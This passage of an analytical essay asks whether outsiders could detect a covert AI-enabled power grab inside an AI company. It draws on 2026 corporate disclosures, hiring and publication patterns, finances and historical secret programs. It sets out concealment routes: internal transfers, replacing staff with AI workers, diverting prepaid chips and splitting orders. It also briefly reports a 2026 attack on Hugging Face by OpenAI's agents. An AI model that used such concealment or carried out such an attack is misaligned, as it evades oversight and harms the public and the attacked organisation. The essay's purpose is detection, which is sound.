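Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research its models perform. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that the share Claude "leads" had reached 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reports these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. In informal staff polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

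Even an accurate index would include only the projects that the company counted. A group running a secret project could leave it out, and readers of the index would have no way to notice.

Companies also tell the public less than they tell evaluators. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

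METR could make such comparisons because it had inside access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used them. For the later assessment of Anthropic, METR also saw how much compute the company used for training in many areas, and how spending on AI agents had changed over time. Outsiders drawing up a compute balance have to guess these numbers.

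Outsiders still have to guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a few cases, Anthropic considered the information too sensitive to show even to METR.

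## What do hiring, publications and financial records reveal?

Anthropic could choose which of METR's findings the public would read. It has less control over some other information, because a company that recruits strangers has to tell them what the job is, and a company listed on a stock exchange has to publish its accounts.

### Job postings and new staff

A job posting lists the job's location and the skills required, often long before the new team has anything to show. In April 2018, Bloomberg reported that Facebook was forming a team to design its own chips, citing the company's job listings and people familiar with the matter. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, presented its first in-house AI chip in May 2023.

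The Facebook case doesn't show that hiring would give five years' warning of a covert project. Bloomberg also had inside sources, and Facebook advertised the project on its own website, so it can't have been trying very hard to hide it. Plotters could recruit people they already know, or describe the job so vaguely that it would fit almost any engineer.

After recruits start work, their profiles on sites such as LinkedIn may show where they came from. Several drone engineers leaving the same defense contractor for the same AI company would be better evidence than a job posting, since companies also advertise jobs they never fill. But people write these profiles themselves and can leave out a new employer.

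Visa filings can reveal hiring even when employees publish nothing. Before an American company can employ a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, it must file an application with the Department of Labor, which regularly publishes the employer's name, the job title, the wage and the place of work. An address where the company has no known office would be worth visiting. But the filings don't cover American citizens, and security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so the filings would miss most recruits to a weapons project.

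Departures are harder to interpret. If half of a research team leaves within a month, its members may have objected to something, or a rival may have offered them more money. Outsiders usually can't tell which unless someone who left leaks the reason.

Most people working on a covert AI power grab would have the same skills as the company's other staff. The exceptions would mainly be people needed to turn AI capabilities into physical or political power, such as engineers who can mass-produce weapons or political operatives who know how to take over a ministry. Plotters might also want security specialists to find out which colleagues are likely to talk.

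AI companies have ordinary uses for nearly all of these people. They employ weapons experts to test whether a model would help terrorists, and lobbyists to influence legislation. They also have real security needs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic spent $2.75 million on personal security for its chief executive in 2025, which the company says a security study supported. A recruit would be suspicious mainly if no product or safety test called for their skills, such as someone hired to run an ammunition factory at a company that sells only software.

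### Why AI workers weaken the sign

*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* predicts that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A secret team of 50 would be less than 1% of that workforce, and the company could staff it through internal transfers without posting any jobs.

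The essay also describes how a company could avoid a suspicious wave of departures by replacing junior researchers with AI systems and moving those researchers to teams outside the secret project. Even if it dismissed them, it could say it wanted a smaller, more talented staff, as Elon Musk did at Twitter.

One reviewer of the essay doubted that AI companies would reorganize so readily, arguing that they respect their employees' wishes and change slowly. The author thought this reasonable but gave it little weight. If the reviewer is right, the reorganization would take longer and more employees would notice it, but outsiders still wouldn't know unless employees told them.

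Outsiders could look for the opposite sign, a company that achieves increasingly more with the same number of people. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about $6.6 million per employee. If its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion continued for a year, it would be $12.8 million per employee. Most of that difference comes from fast-growing sales, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much work AI systems do, and no evidence of whether any of the work is secret.

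### When researchers stop publishing

A secret project may also take researchers away from work they used to publish. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred an American atomic bomb project in 1942 partly from such a silence. To notice one, an outsider first needs to know how often a team normally publishes. If its papers appear at random times,

chance of no papers in a period = e^(−number of papers expected in that period)

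If papers came out at random times, a team that averages one a month would have a 5% chance of publishing nothing for three months. For a team that averages one every three months, a gap would have to last nine months to be equally surprising. Someone watching 100 of the more productive teams would expect about five to publish nothing in any three-month period. Real papers also cluster around conference deadlines, which makes gaps more common than these estimates.

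Finished papers keep appearing after their authors have moved to other work, and company policy can lengthen that delay. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. If a team that published monthly followed such a rule, its papers would stop appearing about six months after the work stopped, and outsiders would need another three months to notice. A decisive acceleration could be over by then.

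AI companies' commercial secrecy makes a lack of publications even less informative. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and the amount of computing used, and OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons. If a company has already stopped publishing its most valuable methods, outsiders can't tell from its publications when the people who develop them move to a secret project.

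A company could also keep publishing as many papers as before. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts suggest that AI could easily fill the gap left by 50 researchers. Outsiders would have to look for subjects that disappear from the company's papers, and check whether the people who used to write about them now write about anything else. Patents are too slow for this, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing.

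### What a secret project would cost

The essay's range of possible costs comes from holding training costs fixed and extrapolating, a method its author calls naive. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about $12 billion, so the main scenario's range of $10 billion to $100 billion is mostly above it. At Epoch AI's standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion would pay for slightly more than Google's three buildings in Omaha, and $100 billion for about eleven such sites.

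In 2025, the essay's author had to look to other industries for comparisons, such as the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in current money) and a gas project in Australia ($54 billion). The largest share sale on the list was the oil company Saudi Aramco's, which raised about $30 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the total at $107.3 billion, including a private sale of shares to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

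One listing therefore raised more money than the essay's main scenario would cost. The author had also wondered whether investors would give billions to a company that did not release its best models. Investors bought Anthropic's shares two weeks after METR reported on the company's unreleased models, although Anthropic also had a very successful public product.

The table compares the two ends of the scenario with figures that The Tech Portal took from Anthropic's amended filing and its listing.

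| Anthropic's finances, autumn 2026 | Amount | Share needed for a $10 billion project | Share needed for a $100 billion project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All committed purchases and leases | $895.4 billion | 1.1% | 11% |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.8 billion | 7.6% | 76% |
| Raised in the listing and private sale | $107.3 billion | 9.3% | 93% |
| Commitments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion | 14% | 143% |

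Comparing the project's cost with all commitments makes the project look easier to hide than it would be, because those payments are spread over many years. If the project had to be finished within one year, the last row would be the fairer comparison. A $100 billion project would exceed that year's commitments, and a $10 billion project would take up about a seventh of them. A $70 million project, at the low end of the essay's full range, would take up a thousandth.

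Legitimate spending has grown fast enough to change what a company could hide. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi, so a $10 billion project would have exceeded its entire computing bill that year.

### What Anthropic had to disclose

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft confidentially, and it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. The SEC therefore had a draft nearly five months before journalists and other outsiders could read the statement.

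*OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported on June 8 that OpenAI had also filed a confidential draft. The company had not decided when to list, and said some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. No public OpenAI registration statement is known so far, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' commitments in the same detail.

Even with a public filing, the size of the commitments depends on what people count. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure. thezvi puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $895.4 billion in the table includes all committed purchases and leases, so mistaking the $417 billion for the total would understate it by more than half.

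The contracts that Anthropic filed with the S-1 omit figures that would help outsiders estimate its computing capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the price a supplier charged for each block of chips was blacked out, so outsiders can't divide Anthropic's payments by it. Anthropic had also removed the units of capacity that determine when Amazon provides financing. The rules allow a company to withhold information that it treats as private and considers immaterial to investors. Personal expenses get less protection, and the $97,055 cost of the chief executive's private flights in 2025 is public.

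The filing is more informative about who controls the company. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. In thezvi's reading, the founders could overrule the trust if enough employees sided with them. The arrangement is lawful and public, so it is not a sign of a covert plot. But outsiders can learn from it how few people a plotter would need to persuade or deceive, and that ordinary shareholders who became suspicious could not outvote the founders.

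Rijo also describes two agreements that let the chief executive vote shares belonging to charitable funds. American rules generally require listed companies to disclose dealings with insiders worth more than $120,000. If executives rented the company's chips through their own private firm and obeyed these rules, investors should be able to read about it. But executives who gave the chips to a secret team inside the company would have no such transaction to report.

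### Why payments don't show what the chips do

Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, regardless of how much it uses. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* explains that if Anthropic buys less from Amazon than it promised, it has to pay the difference. So below the promised minimum, the bill is the same whether the chips serve customers, run a secret project or stand idle.

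Amazon should still know how much of its service Anthropic uses, even if the bill doesn't depend on usage. It has reasons to pay attention, since it has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and sells competing AI services. But it has no votes, no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. Its usage figures also wouldn't reveal who inside Anthropic was using the chips or why.

Some of the chip rent doesn't involve any cash. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) for equipment that it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow by about $93 million in a year if nobody made a payment. An outsider who could see every transfer from Anthropic's bank accounts would miss this rent until the notes came due.

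The profit figures could reveal a large project if its costs came on top of ordinary spending. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, a change of about $1.5 billion. Spending an extra $10 billion over a year would add $2.5 billion to each quarter's costs, and investors would want to know where the money had gone. An extra $1 billion would add $250 million a quarter, which could go unnoticed when results change by $1.5 billion from one quarter to the next.

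Diverting chips the company already pays for adds no such cost. If plotters took the chips from customers, revenue might fall or grow more slowly. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on meeting revenue targets, so a large diversion might lose the company some of that money. Anthropic blacked out those targets too, so only Google and people inside Anthropic can tell how close it is to missing one.

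If the plotters took the chips from other research, revenue wouldn't change either, and they could truthfully record the spending as research. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve the next generation of AI. Investors who have accepted that plan would expect heavy spending on automated research, which a secret capability lead would also require.

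### Suppliers, lenders and political donations

Outsiders can also look at suppliers' financial reports. A listed chip supplier publishes its sales, and American accounting rules require it to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, though not to name that customer. This could reveal a major unknown buyer. But if the supplier's annual sales were $100 billion, a buyer would have to spend $10 billion in one year to reach the threshold, and an order for 10,000 chips would fall far below it.

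Lenders ask what a project is for and how its owner will repay them, so when a company borrows for a specific data center, the loan documents may describe the site, its future tenant and the expected completion date. In October 2025, Meta moved its Hyperion data center in Louisiana into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of it. This kind of arrangement gives outsiders more documents to look for, but it also takes much of the spending out of the technology company's own accounts. A plotter with Anthropic's cash reserves would not need to borrow for a $10 billion project.

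The essay mentions trading as another source of money. A company could give a trading firm limited access to its models, or use them to trade on its own account. Large American investment managers have to publish many of their shareholdings every quarter, but not their methods, and good results would look like skill or luck.

Government plotters can keep even the existence of a budget secret. The United States publishes only the totals of its two intelligence budgets, which together came to a little over $100 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. A project costing $10 billion a year would be about a tenth of that. The essay says a government paying for such a project would probably also want to secure and inspect it, so at least some officials would know about it. Their knowledge would be of little help to outsiders if those officials were the plotters.

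Political spending leaves better records. American lobbyists report every quarter how much they spend and which bills they work on, and political committees have to name donors who give more than $200. But some nonprofits can spend money on politics without naming their donors. Anthropic's $20 million gift to one such group, Public First Action, became public in February 2026 because Anthropic announced it.

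OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee on the other side of the debate over AI regulation, with more than $100 million in promised funding. Large AI companies and their leaders now openly spend such sums on elections and legislation, so a big donation is weak evidence of a plot. Money that reached the people who command troops or count votes would be far more suspicious, but it would be unlikely to appear in a lobbying report.

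### Following chips the way banks follow money

Banks have to know who their customers are, watch their accounts for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. One common trick they look for is splitting a large cash deposit into many small ones. Plotters could split a large chip order in the same way. If ten companies with unrelated names each buy 1,000 chips, every order looks modest until somebody notices that the companies share an address or a director.

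One proposal would adapt these anti-money-laundering methods to AI. The system would look for connections across public traces of computing, such as company registers, customs records, job postings and satellite images, but many of the most useful records are not public.

| Record | Who can see it now |
|---|---|
| Company registers | Anyone, but often without the real owners |
| Customs records | Buyers of trade data, for some countries |
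| Building and air permits | Anyone who knows which authority to ask |
| Job postings | Anyone |
| Electricity and water use at one site | The utility and its customer |
| Bank payments | The banks, and authorities with legal grounds |
| Use of rented chips | The cloud company and its customer |

Even the authorities may not know who really owns a company. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their real owners to its financial crime unit. An investigator who found ten companies making suspicious purchases might be unable to show that one person owned them all.

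C4ADS's tracing of restricted chips is the best evidence that combining such records can work. But its investigators knew what to look for because export rules clearly defined it. No law forbids a company to own more chips than its products need, so investigators of a possible plot would first have to decide what counts as suspicious. If they defined it too broadly, they would flag many honest companies. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

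The proposal is still a sketch, and nobody has published a test showing how many hidden sites such a system would find or how often it would flag an innocent company. In a fairly simple first test, researchers could take the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database, give the system only records from before each site became publicly known, and count how many it found. The result would probably overstate how well the system finds plotters' sites, because most of the owners in the database were not trying to hide. The test also would not measure whether the system can catch insiders who divert their own company's chips, since they make no purchase for it to flag.

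## How early were secret programs of the past detected from outside?

Nobody has run such a test on data centers, but outsiders have uncovered other secret programs, and the dates show how long it took them. Most of these were weapons projects or frauds, and none was an AI power grab. Each delay has two parts:

delay = time until the first outside sign + time until someone able to act is convinced

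In some cases the second part lasted for years.

### The first atomic bombs

The United States set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein signed a letter warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1940, Soviet researchers learned from a *New York Times* article how far American and German work had advanced, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb.

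The physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had recently helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, inferred an American bomb project after noticing that American journals were printing nothing new about nuclear physics. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, according to The New York Review of Books. Linda Hall Library says that he also found nothing from Britain or Germany on fission, the splitting of atoms, going back two years.

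Flyorov was right that the United States had a bomb project, but the missing papers alone couldn't prove it. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were doing war work. An American who applied Flyorov's method to Soviet journals in the spring of 1942 would have inferred a bomb project that didn't exist. American physicists had also begun holding back papers in 1940 to keep them from Germany, well before the United States had a large project.

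Seven months before Flyorov's letter, in September 1941, a Soviet spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Soviet intelligence also obtained a secret British report saying that a bomb was feasible. According to The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference without the spies' information. Stalin approved a small program in 1942, about three years after the American committee first met.

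Even then, the leaks did not fully convince Soviet leaders. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the enemy had planted the reports to make the Soviet Union waste money. A spy inside the American project later supplied a planned date for the first test, but Soviet leaders still felt no urgency. They gave their own bomb program unlimited resources only in August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

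Four years later, the Americans were the outsiders. According to Cabinet (2009), they had no spies in the Soviet project and relied on indirect signs. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show how they detected the first Soviet nuclear test, held in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. On September 3, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces of it on the filters. President Truman announced the test 25 days after the explosion, on September 23.

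This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The Air Force could tolerate so many false alarms because it had a much better test for the alerts that mattered. It sent more planes to collect air samples, and two laboratories analyzed the dust in them. The Navy contributed samples of rainwater. Los Alamos concluded that most of the radioactivity came from fission that had probably occurred within the previous month, which ruled out an earthquake.

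Some senior officials still didn't want to believe it and needed further evidence, according to a Modern War Institute article. In the article's view, probably no one will have an equivalent of those paper filters when the first superintelligence appears.

Air sampling also detected the Soviet program only after the Soviet Union tested a bomb. By then the crash program had been running for four years, and American analysts had badly misjudged its progress. They knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but thought it would most probably have its first one in mid-1953. Seventeen days after the Air Force obtained the radioactive filters, on September 20, an office of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) repeated that date. The same office had overlooked a useful clue from CIA agents, who had learned that factories in Soviet-occupied Germany were producing distilled calcium, which the Soviet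 Union needed to make uranium metal.

The detection system had operated routinely only since that spring. According to Physics Today, the test might have stayed secret without it.

### Iraq's hidden factories

Iraq hid a much larger program for nine years. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly working to enrich uranium, which means increasing its share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. By 1991 the program had cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Davis and Kay, who wrote the paper, both took part in the inspections after the Gulf War.

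Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were already checking the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The IAEA could have called for a special inspection of other buildings, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had asked for one in Iraq. Inspectors who checked only the computing jobs that a data center's owner had declared could miss a diversion in the same way.

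Analysts also looked for the wrong technology. Iraq relied mainly on calutrons, which use large magnets to separate the two forms of uranium. The United States had used them in the 1940s and found them slow and inefficient, so experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Iraq was developing centrifuges too, but it had improved the calutrons with modern computer controls. No export control list covered the parts. European foundries cast the big iron cores in a rough shape that aroused no suspicion, and Iraqi workshops finished them.

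The Iraqis told inspectors that they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because they thought buying the supplies would attract attention. Outside monitoring therefore affected the program without exposing it. Plotters who know which purchases outsiders watch can likewise reject methods that require them.

The main calutron plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, was easy to see but hard to interpret. It had a 175-megawatt substation, enough for a large data center, but no visible air defenses and no rows of fences. During the war, American analysts thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. A plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. The Americans became convinced that the building was important only when reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it.

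UN inspectors who reached Tarmiya in May 1991 ruled out centrifuges and missiles. During their visit, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge calutron project, which made the evidence much easier to interpret. On June 28, inspectors climbed a water tower at a military compound and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the desert. Iraqi security men fired at the inspectors as they chased and photographed the trucks.

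On July 7, Iraq gave the UN an account of what it called its peaceful nuclear program, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British government investigation. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that by September, at least three officials with detailed knowledge of the program had defected. One of them told inspectors which room in Baghdad held the documents.

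Exposing the program took a lost war, intrusive inspections and a leak. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the failure to detect it sooner led to broader inspection rights in countries that accept them.

### A tip and a photograph at Natanz

Iran began building an enrichment plant near Natanz in 2001. The public heard about it on August 14, 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, described Natanz and another secret site, Arak, at a press conference in Washington (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012).

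American intelligence already knew about both sites. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that the United States had suspected them for about a year, based on images and purchasing data. It had given the IAEA their exact coordinates in mid-2002, some weeks before the press conference. An earlier post, *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), claims that someone leaked the American findings to the exiles. If so, the site became public through a leak, after images and purchasing data had revealed it.

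The exiles identified the right site, Natanz, but thought it was a factory for reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, used their rough location to search a commercial image archive and found a photograph from September 16, 2002, according to Iran Watch. In December, ISIS said that the buildings were more likely to house centrifuges and that the plant did not seem to be running. The photograph helped correct the exiles' tip, although ISIS's report also relied on unnamed "other sources," as the Arms Control Association noted.

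Outsiders therefore exposed the site within 20 months of the start of construction, before it had produced anything. But Iran later told the IAEA that it had begun work on centrifuges in 1985, about 16 years before there was a large plant to photograph.

A second Iranian plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, stayed out of public view for longer. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) compares archived images and dates the start of construction to between June 2006 and June 2007. Iran told the IAEA about the site on September 21, 2009, and the United States announced it four days later. An American official said Iran had confessed because it knew American intelligence had found the plant. But Common Dreams (2009) quotes an official document from the same day to argue that the Americans did not know why Iran had come forward.

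Anyone could have bought the June 2007 image more than two years before the announcement. It showed construction, but without a tip, few people outside government would have known which of Iran's many construction sites to study.

### Chinese missile silos

The discovery of China's new missile silos in 2021 is the best example of researchers finding a secret program without a public tip. China had put large inflatable domes over silos at a training site, and Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, searched commercial satellite images of the deserts of northern China for more of them. He found a grid of about 120 construction sites near Yumen, many with the same domes. The *Washington Post* reported the discovery on June 30, about 16 months after work seems to have begun.

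Less than four weeks later, the Federation of American Scientists described a second field near Hami, with room for about 110 silos. Construction there had begun in March, five months before researchers found it. The first discovery probably made the second easier, because other researchers now knew what a new silo field looked like and that China was building them on this scale.

Some Chinese commentators said that the Yumen site was a wind farm. The photographs made that very unlikely, but they couldn't show how many silos would ever hold a missile. US Strategic Command suggested that the public was only then discovering what the command had been warning about, so governments may have known earlier.

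In Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors*, Lewis explains that analysts rarely see a weapon, so they study the infrastructure around it and infer what that infrastructure is for. This can leave them convinced while everyone else is still unsure. In February 2022, his group saw Russian armored vehicles lining up on a road near Ukraine and told several reporters that an invasion would begin within 24 to 48 hours. The reporters thought the radar image was too blurry to use. The group then found a traffic jam in the same place on Google Maps at about 3:30 a.m. and published its findings a few hours before the invasion.

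### Madoff and the frauds nobody finds

Financial fraud leaves outsiders much less to photograph. By the early 1990s at the latest, the New York fund manager Bernard Madoff was paying older investors with money from new ones. In 1999, a Boston investment firm asked its analyst Harry Markopolos to copy Madoff's strategy. Markopolos later testified that he suspected fraud within minutes and needed about four hours to show mathematically that the returns were impossible.

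He used only numbers available outside Madoff's firm. Madoff claimed to own shares in large American companies and to limit his losses with options, contracts that pay out if the market falls. Such shares lose value in many months, but Madoff rarely reported a losing month. He would also have needed more options to protect the money he managed than existed on the exchange he said he used. A compute balance is the same kind of calculation, but in Madoff's case the numbers were public and the gap was far too large to be an error.

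Markopolos took his analysis to the SEC in May 2000 and returned with more evidence several times. His 2005 submission was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud." The SEC investigated but found no fraud. In 2009, its inspector general concluded that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 but had never verified Madoff's trades with an independent party, a step that would have exposed him.

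In December 2008, during the financial crisis, investors asked to withdraw about $7 billion that Madoff did not have. He confessed to his sons, who reported him. This leak exposed him more than eight years after an outsider had given the regulator convincing evidence.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group accounted for most of the discoveries. Employees revealed about 17%, the media and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC about 7%.

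Many frauds therefore came to light without an employee going public. But some of the journalists and regulators probably had inside sources, so the study doesn't show how many cases outsiders uncovered without a leak. Financial rewards also mattered. In health care, where employees who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, they revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

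These figures cover only frauds that somebody found. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how many stay hidden. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and its former clients had to find new auditors while investors and journalists watched them closely. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra attention exposed every fraud among them,

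share of frauds normally exposed = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at Andersen's former clients

To illustrate with invented numbers, if 3% of other companies and 9% of the former clients were caught, then one third of frauds would normally be caught. The economists' estimate from the real data was also about a third, but the true share may be lower because even close attention probably missed some frauds. The economists estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

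The estimate depends on Andersen's clients being typical, which the economists checked by comparing them with other companies before the collapse. It also concerns companies that publish audited accounts, and a secret AI project would have no accounts of its own to audit.

### Two AI incidents in 2026

Two AI incidents in the summer of 2026 show that how soon an incident comes to light can depend heavily on the victim. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents five days after it began. In the other incident, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, was accessed on June 18. The Australian government learned of it only when it was told on September 10, 84 days later.

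In both incidents, the victim's computers could have recorded what happened, but only Hugging Face is known to have raised the alarm itself. Plotters who broke into a ministry or a rival company would also risk leaving records for the victim to find. If they used only their own company's chips and models, no outside victim would have such records.

### Comparing the delays

| Hidden activity | Start | First outside sign | Exposure | Delay | Did it take a leak? |
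|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and British bomb project | October 1939 | Press article, 1940; missing papers, April 1942 | 1942, to Soviet leaders | About 3 years | Probably; spies reported it |
| First Soviet atomic test | August 29, 1949 | September 3, 1949 | September 23, 1949 | 25 days | No |
| Iraqi enrichment program | 1982 | Unexplained plant at Tarmiya, early 1991 | July 1991 | About 9 years | A defector helped greatly |
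| Natanz plant | 2001 | Images and purchases, about late 2001 | August 2002 | 8 to 20 months | For the public, yes |
| Fordow plant | June 2006 to June 2007 | Not public | September 2009 | 27 to 39 months | Unknown |
| Yumen silos | Early 2020 | June 2021 | June 30, 2021 | About 16 months | No |
| Hami silos | March 2021 | July 2021 | July 26, 2021 | About 5 months | No |
| Madoff's fraud | Early 1990s or before | Complaint in 1992; Markopolos's analysis, 2000 | December 2008 | 16 years or more | Yes |
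| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | By July 16, 2026 | July 16, 2026 | 5 days | No |
| Access to Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | None known | September 10, 2026 | 84 days | Someone had to tell the government |

Ten cases are far too few to calculate how often outsiders succeed, and the delays don't all measure the same thing. For example, the 25-day delay in 1949 runs from the Soviet nuclear test. Measured from the start of the Soviet crash program, it would be 49 months.

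The four exposures that clearly needed no leak each took less than a year and a half. In each, outsiders had a sign that was hard to explain innocently, such as fresh fission products or rows of domes over holes in the desert. At Tarmiya and Natanz, outsiders had to work out what an industrial building was for, and at least some of them got it wrong. A data center is much more like those buildings than like a missile silo.

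The number of people involved matters too. Iraq's program employed about 27,000 people, any of whom might have defected, while Madoff's fraud needed only a few helpers and lasted longer. A plot that used AI systems in place of staff would also involve few people.

The sample's most serious weakness is that it omits programs nobody ever found, which makes outsiders look faster than they are. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of exposing a secret program each year, and every program ends after three years and leaves no trace. They would expose 49% of the programs, and those would take less than two years on average to expose. At the same annual chance, a program that never ended would take five years on average to expose. South Africa built six atomic bombs and dismantled them before its president announced this in 1993. Other governments had long suspected a program, but if he had said nothing,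 the public might still be arguing about whether the bombs existed.

Other omissions make outsiders look slower than they were. Intelligence agencies may have found some of these programs long before the public did, and governments sometimes use private pressure to stop a secret program without announcing that it existed. Historians also write more about spectacular failures, such as Iraq and Madoff, than about plans that somebody noticed in the first month.

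The table also leaves out false alarms, because it lists only activities that were real. Lehman (2016) describes how American air sampling in the early Cold War gave remarkably accurate data on Soviet nuclear tests and plutonium, yet military analysts used the data to support claims that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles. American intelligence missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, then judged before the 2003 invasion that Iraq was rebuilding it. The WMD Commission, which the president set up to investigate the mistake, reported that searchers had found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild the program.

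## When do several weak signs amount to evidence?

A covert AI power grab may never produce a sign as clear as fission products on a filter, which have no innocent explanation. Outsiders might prefer to wait for such a sign after a mistake like the one over Iraq in 2003, but they are more likely to have several weak signs at once, such as a larger data center, slower service and a few odd purchases. They need a way to work out how strong these signs are as evidence when combined.

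### Bayes' rule

The calculation needs three numbers. The prior is the probability of a plot before anyone looks for signs. The hit rate is how often a sign appears when a plot is under way, and the false alarm rate is how often it appears when none is. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, is simplest with odds:

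odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 AI companies is hiding a plot in any given year, so the odds are 1 to 999. A sign appears at 80% of the companies with a plot and at 10% of those without one, which makes the likelihood ratio 8. For a company that shows the sign, the odds rise to 8 to 999, a probability of about 0.8%.

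The figure is low, even though the sign catches four plots in five, because innocent companies are far more numerous. Of 100,000 companies, 100 would have a plot, and 80 of those would show the sign. So would 9,990 innocent companies, about 125 for every plot caught.

Two more signs of the same quality raise the probability to about 34% if all three are independent, because the ratios then multiply to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Independence means that an innocent company with one sign is no more likely than other innocent companies to show another, and that the same is true among plotters.

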